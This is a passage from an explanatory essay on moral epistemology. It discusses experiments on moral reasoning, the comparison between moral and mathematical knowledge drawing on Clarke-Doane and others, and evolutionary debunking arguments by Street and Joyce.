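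These trials are the best evidence that moral arguments can change both opinions and conduct outside the laboratory. They do not show how the arguments worked, since students may have been swayed by vivid descriptions or by each other. In the first trial, students' stated views on the ethics of meat were only weakly related to what they bought (a correlation of −0.13), so some may have changed what they bought without changing their beliefs. But students did not simply agree with whatever they read. In the charity group, those who read Peter Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were slightly less inclined than the others to give luxuries up.

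*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared students in a moral philosophy course with students in other courses. The course changed students' moral views, mainly because they came to trust their intuitions less. More deliberation, by contrast, was associated with greater confidence in their views. Haidt is right that intuitions usually hold people's moral views in place, but people can evidently learn to question whether an intuition deserves trust.

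### Can a quick judgment respond to reasons?

The philosopher Joshua May, in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), rejects the contrast drawn so far between fast intuition and slow reasoning. He thinks that reasoning is forming one belief on the basis of others, and that people can do this quickly and without noticing. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may be following it. The driver has inferred this from what he saw and what he knows about children, though he could not have put the inference into words in time.

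May argues that moral intuitions show the same kind of sophistication. In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser gave people pairs of cases that differed in one respect. People judged harm to be worse when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, intended it as a means rather than foresaw it as a side effect, or caused it through physical contact. When the researchers asked for explanations, people generally mentioned action and contact, but most could not state the distinction between a means and a side effect, which philosophers have defended for centuries.

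May also points out that emotions seem to influence moral judgments less than Haidt's model requires. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of many experiments in which researchers made people feel disgusted, for instance with a bad smell, before asking for moral judgments. The disgust made judgments only very slightly harsher, and the effect may disappear if one allows for unpublished studies that found nothing. May thinks people are often disgusted by an act because they already believe it is wrong.

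This removes one argument against the causal claim, since it shows that a quick judgment can still rest on reasons, but it does not show that moral judgments do. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke without having reasons, and Lieberman's finding about people who grew up with a sibling suggests that some moral intuitions work in the same way. So it matters which features an intuition responds to. People judge an intentional injury more severely than an accident, and almost anyone would count the intention as a reason. They also judge a push more severely than the pull of a lever, but it is much less clear that this difference is a reason.

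Boudon's "metaconscious" reasons resemble May's unconscious inferences, but May requires only an inference from one belief to another, whereas Boudon thinks that people must also see their reasons as objectively valid. If the distinction between means and side effects is one of Mary's implicit reasons in Boudon's sense, she should recognise it once a philosopher states it. But her recognising it would be only weak evidence that it was her reason, because many of the people in the Swedish park wrongly recognised opinions as their own.

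### Telling an implicit reason from an invented one

Researchers can sometimes tell that a reason is invented because they know the real cause of the judgment. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. The participants then read several stories, including one about Dan, a student representative who tries to choose topics that both professors and students will enjoy discussing. When the story contained the word, some participants thought that Dan had done something wrong, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something.

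Without hypnosis, we can still test a supposed reason on other cases. Suppose a woman says that Julie and Mark were wrong to sleep together because it might ruin their relationship as siblings. We can ask her about siblings who start a business together when most such businesses end in bitter quarrels, and about a brother and sister who sleep together without knowing that both will die in an accident the next morning. If she condemns the second pair as strongly as Julie and Mark but doesn't object to the business, the danger to the relationship is not her main reason. She may have a different reason, such as a rule about families, but that rule should also fit her other judgments. It is best to ask about these cases on another day, as Royzman and colleagues did, because people who have just given a reason may adjust their next answer to fit it.

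A supposed reason should also predict something the researcher does not already know. Anyone can find a plausible reason for an opinion they already know, which was Opp's complaint about Boudon, but it is harder to predict the opinion from the reason. If people condemn surveillance because they think governments abuse it, those who trust their government should object less. A researcher can test this by measuring trust in one survey and opinions about surveillance in another, months apart.

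However, a reason invented to defend an opinion can later become a cause of it. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues used a similar trick to reverse some of the answers 140 people had given about politics, and asked half of them to give arguments for their answers. A week later, participants' real opinions had moved towards the reversed answers, and considerably further among those who had argued for them. The arguments had nothing to do with the original opinions but helped to produce the new ones, which, on Moser's account, could now rest on them. So even if someone thought of a reason only after making a judgment, her judgment might not now survive without it.

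### Factual beliefs that people defend after the fact

This evidence would count against reasons in morality in particular only if people formed their factual beliefs differently, and often they do not. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right. They explained their choice by the knit or feel of the material, and nobody mentioned the pair's position.

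Choice blindness also occurs outside morality. In the first choice blindness experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and were then asked to explain their choice, but on some trials the researchers first secretly handed them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. The effect extends beyond matters of taste, such as attractiveness, to memories of fact. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers secretly changed some answers and asked participants to justify them. Most participants missed at least some of the changes, and most of those who did later remembered the event as the false answers described it.

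Logic gives an even closer parallel. In Peter Wason's puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than 4 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, the cards that the rule mentions. If the rule is changed to "if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 4 on the other", A and 4 become the right answer, and most people choose them again. Wason and Jonathan Evans found in 1975 that people gave bad reasoning for the wrong choice and excellent reasoning for the right one. Since people chose the same cards both times, it seems likely that the cards had caught their attention and that the reasoning came afterwards.

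People also keep factual beliefs after losing the evidence for them. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which participants read cases suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious, but most still believed in the connection. This closely resembles dumbfounding, yet nobody has concluded from it that the participants' views about firefighters were not beliefs.

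These experiments differ too much in difficulty to show whether post hoc justification is more common in morality. Swapping a photograph of a stranger is not comparable to reversing an opinion about surveillance. But the experiments do show that post hoc justification also occurs outside morality. If it made the causal claim false for moral convictions, it would also make a similar claim false for much of what people believe about the world.

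A defender of Haidt can still argue that factual beliefs are more open to correction after people have defended them. People who have defended a false belief about a bridge may have to give it up when the bridge falls down, and they can also be argued out of it. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk to an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the system answered the particular evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. That is not obviously a larger change than Rachels's essay produced among students in California, but people hold conspiracy theories more stubbornly than most factual beliefs.

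Discussion made a larger difference with Wason's puzzle. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to students in 1998, 9% solved it alone, whereas about three-quarters of small groups did. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people reason lazily about their own views but assess other people's arguments fairly well. Their chapter *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* asks whether sound arguments can change people's minds about morality. After the discussions of Rachels's essay, 54% of students agreed with its conclusion. Anyone who doubts the solution to the puzzle can check what each card would show, but the students had no comparable way to check whether the pleasure of eating meat justifies the suffering.

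## Are moral beliefs justified in the way mathematical beliefs are?

People know that there are infinitely many primes, although nobody could check them all. They know it by thinking. If thinking can justify that belief, perhaps it can also justify the belief that it is wrong to jump a queue. Plato compared knowledge of the good to knowledge of geometry, and several English philosophers took up the comparison in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

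John Locke claimed in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that people could prove moral claims as they prove mathematical ones. One example he gave was "Where there is no property there is no injustice". He defined property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of that right, so without property there is nothing to violate. Locke thought this was as certain as anything in Euclid. But as David Hume later objected, it is certain only because of how Locke defined the words. It also doesn't tell Mary whether people have a right to their places in a queue.

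Ralph Cudworth used the analogy with mathematics to argue that right and wrong do not depend on anyone's will. He thought that even God could not make a triangle without the properties of a triangle, or make an act good merely by commanding it. Samuel Clarke, lecturing in 1705, offered a rule that bears more directly on Mary's case. A man who thinks it unreasonable for others to treat him in a certain way must think it unreasonable to treat them that way in similar circumstances. Clarke compared denying this to saying that two and three equal five but that five does not equal two and three. In 1728, John Balguy defended Clarke's approach against philosophers who based morality on feeling. He held that we perceive by reason that gratitude is a fitting response to a kindness, much as we perceive that two quantities are equal.

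*Morality is not like mathematics* (Gill, 2019) examines all four philosophers and three contemporary ones, and concludes that the differences between the fields matter more than the similarities. The old examples suggest one difficulty with the comparison. Locke's proposition and Samuel Clarke's rule resemble mathematics because denying them seems contradictory, but they settle few moral questions. A man who pushes into a queue obeys Clarke's rule if he cheerfully lets others push in ahead of him. Balguy's claim about gratitude is more substantive, but denying it is not contradictory.

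### Where reasons run out

Suppose Mary says that the man was wrong to push in because the time he saved came from the people who had waited. Her neighbour asks why that makes it wrong, and then asks the same about each answer she gives. She can keep giving new reasons forever, return to an earlier one, or stop at a claim she gives no reason for. None of these looks like a justification. The German philosopher Hans Albert called this Münchhausen's trilemma, after the baron who claimed he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

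People often use the trilemma against morality in particular, saying that values ultimately rest on premises nobody can prove and so are a matter of choice. Boudon replied that science rests on such premises too. A physicist who predicts an eclipse assumes that the laws of motion will still hold next year. Euclid's proof about primes assumes that every whole number above one has a prime divisor, which can be proved only by assuming something else about the whole numbers. Nobody concludes from this that physics and arithmetic are arbitrary, so the unproved premises of moral arguments are not enough to show that morality is arbitrary.

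Boudon's reply is sound, but an astrologer could use it just as well, since he can't prove his first principles either. To tell whether Mary is more like the mathematician or the astrologer, we need to know what supports each one's first principles.

### Proofs and axioms

James Rachels wrote in 1998 that mathematicians have proofs, while no such familiar method gives access to moral facts. Justin Clarke-Doane replies in *Moral Epistemology* (2014) that a proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are. Anyone can derive moral conclusions from moral axioms in the same way, as in the short argument about getting a little brother to lie. If mathematical beliefs are better justified, it must be because the axioms of mathematics are certain, and people often say that they are self-evident.

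Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that axioms are often more doubtful than theorems. Clarke-Doane's example is the Axiom of Replacement from set theory, which most mathematicians treat as the foundation of their subject. The axiom is roughly that if you replace each member of a set with something else by a definite rule, the results also form a set.

Set theorists use the axiom of Replacement to count past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω + ω. Many set theorists find it obvious that ω + ω exists, and Replacement lets them prove it. But the axiom also has consequences that are not at all obvious. Set theorists write the infinite sizes, in increasing order, as ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Using ℵ₀ itself as a subscript gives a far larger size, using that size as a subscript gives a larger one still, and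 this can be repeated forever. Replacement implies that there is a number larger than everything in this sequence. Clarke-Doane thinks that the axiom is plausible because of its obvious consequences, much as a law of physics is plausible because of the observations it predicts.

If so, mathematicians justify their axioms by something like reflective equilibrium, the method that John Rawls described for ethics. A person starts with particular judgments that seem right and looks for general principles that fit them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever seems less plausible, and continues until her beliefs fit together. The people who became less confident in saving the greatest number after thinking about the surgeon and his five patients took one step of this kind.

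Mathematicians have done the same with principles that once seemed beyond doubt. Euclid took as a basic truth that the whole is greater than the part. But every whole number can be paired with its square (1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9), so there seem to be as many squares as whole numbers, even though most whole numbers are not squares. Galileo concluded that "greater" and "equal" do not apply to infinite quantities. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor instead used pairing as the test of equal size and gave up Euclid's principle for infinite sets.

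### Are the starting points more certain in mathematics?

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that it only makes a person's initial beliefs more consistent with each other. If Mary starts with prejudices, she may still hold them at the end. So the comparison with mathematics depends on whether the judgments that mathematicians start from are more credible than moral ones.

Contrary to one suggestion, some people understand the basic judgments of mathematics without believing them. Some philosophers are error theorists about mathematics, as Mackie was about morality. Hartry Field, for example, understands arithmetic but denies that there are any numbers. Competent mathematicians and logicians who are not error theorists have also doubted very basic claims. George Boolos thought it reasonable to doubt that every set has a set of all its subsets. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which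 calculus rests, and Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every whole number has a successor.

Only error theorists deny that 1 + 1 = 2 or that it is wrong to burn babies for fun. Clarke-Doane thinks that neither belief supports much else. Nelson could accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and still reject most of what other mathematicians believe about numbers. Similarly, someone who condemns burning babies can hold almost any view about the ethics of queuing.

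Clarke-Doane also considers weaker definitions of self-evidence. On one, a claim is self-evident if people find it plausible, even when a theory leads them to deny it. But set theorists disagree about whether it is even plausible that a set could contain itself. Some find such sets pathological, and others think banning them is unnaturally restrictive. On another definition, a claim is self-evident if everyone who understands it *ought* to believe it. But a person who says this of mathematics and not of morality assumes the difference she was supposed to prove.

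The philosopher Brian Leiter has long held that persistent disagreement about foundations distinguishes moral theory from mathematics, at least in degree. Leiter (2018), in *Disagreement, Anti-Realism about Reasons, Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that the best explanation of moral philosophers' long failure to agree is that there are no objective reasons for acting. Clarke-Doane answers that most people have no opinion about the axioms of set theory, and that we should look at what proportion of the people with an opinion disagree. Disagreement among them is notorious. He adds that it is harder to explain away than moral disagreement, because people's interests and religion have little to do with their views about sets.

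This answer shows that the axioms are less secure than outsiders suppose, but also that mathematicians have little need to settle them. Weyl and his opponents could agree about which theorems depended on the disputed principle, and each side could find gaps in the other's proofs. They shared a large body of knowledge of the form "if these axioms are true, so is this theorem". Mary and her neighbour might also agree about what follows from their principles, but they would still have to decide who gets on the bus first.

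Justin Clarke-Doane argues that at least some arithmetic must be true unconditionally, against the physicist Sean Carroll's suggestion in the podcast *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality* that all mathematical knowledge is conditional on axioms. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they remain consistent when someone adds the statement that they are *in*consistent. Consistent theories can therefore disagree even about what follows from the axioms, so a person who thinks mathematical truth is always conditional must say the same about logical consequence. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) imagines a computer that searches for a proof that 0 = 1. Whichever axioms we prefer, the computer would surely either find a proof or run forever.

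Leiter, Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Gideon Rosen debated Clarke-Doane's book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) with him in a 2023 journal symposium. According to the PhilPeople abstract of Clarke-Doane's replies, their objections concerned moral disagreement, moral "perception", the contingency of mathematical practice and the purpose of proof, among other things. Leiter's paper, which he announced as *Realism, Disagreement, and Explanation* (2021), takes up themes from his work on moral disagreement. Clarke-Doane can reply that if moral disagreement shows that there are no moral facts, disagreement among set theorists shows that there are no facts about sets either. Leiter could accept this for the most remote axioms and still insist that there are facts about prime numbers.

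In a book that preceded her paper *The relevance of salience for the epistemology of mathematics* (2023), Dutilh Novaes described a proof as a kind of dialogue, in which a prover tries to convince a sceptic who may challenge any step. Comparing axioms leaves out how such challenges end. A sceptic who challenges Euclid's proof usually either finds a gap or runs out of objections, whereas Mary's neighbour can keep challenging her because there is no agreed point at which he has to give in. A proof cannot justify the axioms it starts from, but it makes the beliefs that mathematicians derive from them unusually easy to check.

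### Does science support mathematics and not morality?

A different argument against the analogy relies on observation. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail and thinks "there goes a proton" with a passer-by who sees some youths set fire to a cat and thinks this is wrong. We have to suppose that there was a proton to explain why the physicist saw the trail, but we can explain the passer-by's judgment by supposing only that he has certain moral views, whether or not they are true. Harman added that physicists use mathematics in their explanations but never seem to need moral principles. He concluded that observation indirectly supports mathematics but does not support morality.

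Clarke-Doane sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Our best scientific theories include mathematical claims.
2. If our best scientific theories include a claim, we have some empirical justification for believing it.
3. Our best scientific theories do not include moral claims.

The first two premises make up the indispensability argument, which W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam developed to defend realism about mathematics. Clarke-Doane has doubts about both. Field tried to show that physicists could in principle restate their theories without numbers. Physicists use numbers to describe the earth's pull on the moon, but numbers have no effect on the moon, and Field thought it mysterious that they should help to explain its orbit. The second premise fits badly with how scientists behave. They demand evidence before they accept a new particle but introduce a new mathematical function whenever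 they find one convenient, which would be reckless if experiments tested functions as they test particles.

Clarke-Doane mostly accepts the third premise. Nicholas Sturgeon suggested that the badness of slavery helps to explain why people turned against it. But we can also explain the change by what slaves suffered and what people learned about it, without adding that slavery was bad. Clarke-Doane therefore concedes that *some* mathematics may have better empirical support than any moral belief. He denies that this helps mathematics as a whole, because physicists have no use for the Axiom of Replacement and may not need very large infinite sets. Quine himself dismissed higher set theory for this reason. If usefulness to science were the only justification for mathematics, much of what mathematicians believe would be unjustified.

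But a critic can accept all of this and still think that Mary is worse off than Euclid. The critic may hold that moral convictions are about as well justified as the most speculative set theory, and that both are much less justified than elementary arithmetic. In the 2024 exchange, Paul Horwich defended a narrower claim, that science supports only those mathematical theories that scientists interpret as being about physical things, such as the geometry of spacetime in general relativity. Clarke-Doane replied that there is no clear line in modern physics between physical and mathematical things. Quantum theorists, for example, describe the world by a vector in an abstract space, and it is hard to say what the physical counterpart of that vector would be.

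Woods (2017), in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement*, reads Harman's argument as a demand for additional reasons to keep our moral beliefs. He thinks nobody can make the same demand of mathematics, logic or beliefs about what people should believe, because making it requires reasoning logically, using some mathematics and supposing that people should follow the evidence. Anyone the argument persuaded to give up those beliefs would lose her grounds for accepting it, whereas she could give up her moral beliefs and keep those grounds.

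This is a better objection to parity than the appeal to proof. It protects only the mathematics the sceptic has to use, which probably includes counting but not the axiom of Replacement. Still, people usually have that part of mathematics in mind when they say that morality is nothing like mathematics.

### Two geometries and two moral codes

Clarke-Doane thinks morality and mathematics differ in an important way, but not in how well people can justify their beliefs. His example, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, is Euclid's parallel postulate. One familiar version states that, given a straight line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove this from Euclid's other axioms and failed, because there are consistent geometries in which it is false.

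In one geometry where Euclid's parallel postulate fails, "point" means any point inside a given circle, and "line" means any straight line across the circle from edge to edge. Given one of these lines and a point not on it, many lines through the point never meet the first line, because any crossing would lie outside the circle, where there are no "points". With suitable definitions of length and angle, Euclid's other postulates still hold. So the parallel postulate is true of Euclid's lines and false of these "hyperbolic" lines. Physicists can investigate which geometry describes physical space, but in pure geometry, whether the postulate is true depends only on what someone means by "line".

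Suppose that two communities have different moral codes. The first uses "ought" for whatever saves the most lives. The second uses a similar word, "ought*", for whatever respects certain rights. Each community is right about its own concept. A man on the footbridge above the runaway trolley knows all this, so he knows that he ought to push the large man off and that he ought* not to. A geometer can study both kinds of line, but the man cannot both push and not push. He still has to decide what to do, even though he knows what each code requires.

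He might ask which of the two is the *real* "ought". Clarke-Doane thinks the answer wouldn't help him. An expert on language could tell him which property his own word refers to, but he already knew that he ought to push. He wants to know whether to let that guide him. He might instead ask which code he has most reason to follow, but the second community also has its own concept of reasons*, and he has most reason* not to push.

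Some philosophers suggest that one of the properties may be more natural, meaning that it marks a real division in the world. Matti Eklund responds by imagining two communities that call different foods "tasty". If all the foods one community likes contain the same chemical element, its word picks out a more natural class, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste.

Clarke-Doane concludes that the remaining question is what to do, in roughly Gibbard's sense, and that this is not a question about facts, even moral ones. The man answers it by forming an intention. Clarke-Doane presents this as a more radical version of Moore's open question, since a person can know even the moral facts about an action and still ask whether to do it.

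### Pluralism and the moral realist

Geometry suggests a view that Clarke-Doane calls "pluralism". A pluralist about a field holds that there are many concepts like the ones people use in that field, and that all of them are equally true of something, independently of human minds and languages. A pluralist about sets, for example, thinks that the disputed axioms hold for some sets and fail for others.

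Pluralism helps mathematical realists with the reliability challenge, the demand to explain how people's beliefs in a field come to match its facts. Set theorists could easily have adopted different axioms, so if there were only one universe of sets, they would seem lucky to have chosen the right ones. For a pluralist, the alternative axioms would also have been true, but of different sets. Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic, because of cases like the computer that searches for a proof that 0 = 1. The claim that there are infinitely many primes is therefore unlike the parallel postulate, and pluralism cannot explain how anyone came to know it.

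A moral realist could be a pluralist too, and Clarke-Doane thinks pluralism is easier to defend in morality than in set theory. Philosophers doubt whether sets exist, whereas moral claims are about people and their actions, and most accounts of properties can easily admit another property. But a realist who accepts that "ought" and "ought*" both pick out real properties must also accept that knowing moral truths leaves open what to do. If she insists that there is only one set of moral truths, she still faces the reliability challenge. Most realists have wanted moral facts that people can know and that also settle what to do.

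Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, concludes that realism and objectivity are in tension. On his view, questions about sets are about something real but don't require a unique answer, while practical questions require one only because they are not questions of fact. If he is right, Mary could have a true and well-justified belief that queue-jumping is wrong and still ask whether to act on it.

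Realists can try to deny that the rival property ought* exists. Rosen (2023), in *On behalf of the moral realist*, took the realist's side in the symposium's dispute over practical deliberation and the nature of properties. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, finds it awkward to claim that very few properties exist but that moral ones are among them. He adds that even if "ought" had no rival, people could ask whether to be guided by it at all. He quotes Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

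Sharon Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, doubts that we can conceive of the man on the footbridge as Clarke-Doane describes him. Perhaps a person doesn't count as understanding "ought" if she accepts that she ought to do something but, without inner conflict or weakness of will, doesn't intend to do it. Learning about another community's code might make the man think again, but Berry thinks he would then be reconsidering whether he really ought to push, not whether to do what he ought.

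In his 2026 comments, Clarke-Doane answers a similar objection, that knowing what one ought to do simply *is* settling what to do. He asks what "settling" means. If it names a factual relation between knowledge and decisions, the second community has its own relation, settling*, and the man must choose between the two. If it expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment, not the fact, has closed the question.

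Berry could accept the last point fairly easily. She suggests that people who sincerely think they ought to do something already intend to do it, so they have nothing left to decide. But Berry would then have to say that an ought-judgment involves more than believing a fact, which is a large part of what noncognitivists have always said. Cognitivists who want moral judgments to be ordinary beliefs, like beliefs about bridges, need a different answer.

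Her other objection is harder for Clarke-Doane to meet. He argues that pluralism cannot work for practical questions because people have to take a stand on them. The man cannot settle whether to push by saying that pushing is good in one sense and bad in another. Berry agrees that the man has to choose, but asks why he must regard his choice as specially correct. He could refuse to push and still admit that people who live by the other code are not mistaken about any fact. He would then have no reason to wonder how he was lucky enough to choose the right code. This would not satisfy many realists, because they think people who live by a cruel code are getting something wrong.

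## Does the origin of moral beliefs give grounds to doubt them?

Realists think that people who live by a cruel code are making a mistake, so realists need to explain how they themselves avoided it. Mary got her first moral feelings from her parents and neighbours, and perhaps from ancestors who had more children because they felt the same way. If these causes would have given her the same convictions no matter what was right or wrong, she would be lucky if her convictions were true.

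### The reliability challenge

Philosophers of mathematics faced this problem first. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf argued that people can know about a thing only if it is causally related to them. An engineer can know about a bridge because light from the bridge reaches her eyes. But numbers, as realists conceive of them, have no effects on anything, so it is unclear how anyone could know about them.

Most philosophers have since given up the idea that knowledge always requires a causal link, but Hartry Field restated the problem without that requirement. Suppose a man writes a list of everything in a locked cellar he has never entered, and we grant that the list is correct. We would still want to know how he did it. If we became convinced that no explanation was possible even in principle, we would start to doubt the list. Field thinks realists about mathematics face a similar problem, because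 they believe mathematicians are mostly right about numbers and need to explain why this is not a huge coincidence.

In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) distinguishes this reliability challenge from the demand to justify one's beliefs, and thinks philosophers often confuse the two. Physicists' need for mathematics may be a good reason to believe in numbers, but it does not explain how people's beliefs about numbers came to match the facts. Conversely, pluralism about sets would explain why set theorists are reliable without giving anyone a reason to accept their theories.

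Benacerraf's version of the problem is less serious for morality, because moral beliefs are mostly about people and actions, which do affect us. Field's version still applies. Mary saw the man push in, but that does not explain how she came to be right that pushing in is wrong.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned the challenge into an argument against realism about morality and other values:

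1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If there are moral truths independent of what people value, natural selection either led people towards them or did not.
3. If it did not, most moral beliefs are probably false, because only an extraordinary coincidence would have made them true.
4. If it did, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they grasped moral truths. But there is a better explanation of their beliefs that does not mention moral truths.
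5. So realists must accept either a far-fetched scepticism or a bad scientific theory.

To support the first step, Street compares common moral judgments with their opposites. People nearly everywhere think that they should return a kindness and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures who thought the reverse would have left few descendants. Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies rather than whole moral beliefs. A chimpanzee, for example, might tend to help another that has groomed it. In her view, people put such tendencies into words, examine them and sometimes reject them, but the tendencies they start with still affect their conclusions. A male lion will often kill cubs that are not his own, and their mother soon mates with him. Street expects that if human beings had evolved like lions, their considered moral views would be very different.

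For the third step, she imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck.

The fourth step compares two explanations of why people value what they do. On the "tracking account", knowing what they had reason to do helped our ancestors. On the "adaptive link account", moral judgments helped because they connected a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who thought they should look after their children did so, and therefore had more surviving descendants, whether or not the thought was true. The adaptive link account needs fewer assumptions. Also, creatures need true beliefs about predators because a predator can eat them, but it is harder to see how overlooking a moral truth would harm them. Finally, people everywhere tend to think that outsiders deserve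 worse treatment than members of their own group. The adaptive link account can explain this, because members of one's own group were more likely to be relatives or to return favours. A defender of the tracking account would have to claim that outsiders really do deserve worse.

The argument depends on its first step, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* gives reasons to doubt the evolutionary hypotheses behind that step. Street herself calls them speculations, but she thinks any other strong influence on people's values would raise the same problem for realists.

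Street would rather give up realism than have people give up their moral beliefs. She suggests that what a person has reason to do depends on which of that person's values would survive if they were all tested against each other. On this view, we should expect evolved values and true ones to overlap. Mary could still be wrong about queues, because her view of them might conflict with other things she values more, but a person whose values were cruel and consistent with each other would not be making a mistake.

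### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce uses the same evolutionary history to argue that moral beliefs are unjustified. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The belief is true, but someone who discovers that hers came from such a pill should stop relying on it until she has checked a history book. Joyce thinks evolution also gave people moral beliefs by a process that didn't depend on whether those beliefs are true. He concludes that "we have no grounds one way or the other" for keeping them, in a passage quoted in *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* (2011).

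A belief can be useful because it is true, so Joyce needs more than the usefulness of moral beliefs to cast doubt on them. Sinclair writes in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology* that Joyce has more recently relied on the claim that nobody has a believable account of how moral facts could explain the mechanisms that produce moral judgments. Sinclair argues that this is ineffective against several plausible views of moral truth. If wrongness consists in something like harming people, for example, it is easy to see how wrongness could have influenced what people think. Joyce still argues from the untrustworthiness of moral intuitions in his latest book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, but Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds his reasons for distrusting them unconvincing.

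### "You only think that because of where you grew up"

These arguments can also be based on upbringing instead of natural selection. An American who sees nothing wrong with a son getting a haircut the day after his father's death would probably have condemned it, just as confidently, if she had grown up among the Hindus whom Shweder interviewed in Bhubaneswar.

By itself, though, this is no reason for her to change her mind. Someone born in Europe in 1300 would probably have believed that the sun goes round the earth, but that doesn't make us doubt modern astronomy, because we have observations that people in 1300 did not. The American can sometimes defend her belief in a similar way. She and the Hindus may disagree about whether the haircut harms the father's soul, and she may have good reasons for her view of souls. But if they agree on all the facts and still have different basic values,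 she can only appeal to her own values, which her upbringing has put in question.

According to the argument from upbringing, people could easily have had different moral beliefs, whereas according to the argument from evolution, some moral beliefs were almost inevitable. To see whether either argument gives us a reason for doubt, we can ask whether moral beliefs are sensitive and whether they are safe.

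### If the moral facts had been different

A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, a person who reads it on a 20-degree day has a true belief about the temperature, but she would have believed the same on a colder day. Michael Ruse argued that moral beliefs are insensitive in the same way. He imagined two worlds, identical except that only one has an objective morality, and claimed that people in both would think and act the same way.

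Mary's belief about the man at the bus stop passes the test easily. If it had not been wrong for him to go to the front, something else would have been different too. Perhaps he would have been there earlier and left only to help someone who had fallen. If Mary had seen this, she would not have condemned him.

The difficulty concerns Mary's basic principles, such as that it is wrong to take an unfair advantage at other people's expense. Most realists think that such a principle, if it is true, could not have been false, just as 7 could not have been divisible by 3. On that view, Ruse's second world is impossible, and asking what Mary would have believed there is like asking what she would have believed if 7 had been divisible by 3.

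Logicians usually evaluate "if A had been true, B would have been true" by checking whether B is true in the possible situations most like our own in which A is true. When A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the statement automatically counts as true. Since Mary's principle could not have been false, it is true both that she would have given it up if it had been false and that she would have kept it. Her principle therefore counts as sensitive regardless of how well she reasons.

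In a later paper, Street replies that we can make sense of different moral truths, even if they are impossible, and ask what people would have believed if those had been the truths. Clarke-Doane answers that this test is too demanding. Some philosophers claim that there are no rocks, only particles arranged in the shape of rocks. We can make sense of their theory, even if it could not have been true. If it had been true, the particles would have looked and felt the same, and people would still have believed in rocks. Belief in rocks therefore fails the test too, but Street does not want to cast doubt on that belief.

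### How easily could people have been wrong?

A belief is safe if the person who holds it could not easily have believed something false instead. If basic moral truths could not have been different, true beliefs about them are unsafe only if people could easily have had other beliefs. An example from Charles Darwin seems to show that they could. He thought that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

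But it would have taken a very different history to turn human beings into something like bees. Clarke-Doane points out that the evolutionary argument actually suggests that people's core moral beliefs are safe. People could hardly have come to think it good to kill their own children, because creatures who thought so would have died out. He adds a calculation. Let p be a basic moral truth. If p could not have been false, its probability is 1. Suppose that evolution made it 99% likely that people would believe p. Then

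P(p is true and people believe it) = 0.99,

so people were almost bound to be right about p. He concludes that information about where our beliefs came from cannot undermine them unless it gives us some reason to think that they are not both sensitive and safe. He calls this principle Modal Security.

The calculation assumes that p is true, which seems circular. Clarke-Doane replies that every explanation of reliability makes this kind of assumption. Scientists who explain why eyesight is reliable, for example, assume that there are physical objects to see. But astrologers could use the same defence if we granted that their basic principles were true, could not have been false and were almost inevitable for people to believe. Clarke-Doane says we should not grant this. So his defence helps moral beliefs only if they already deserve some trust that astrology does not.

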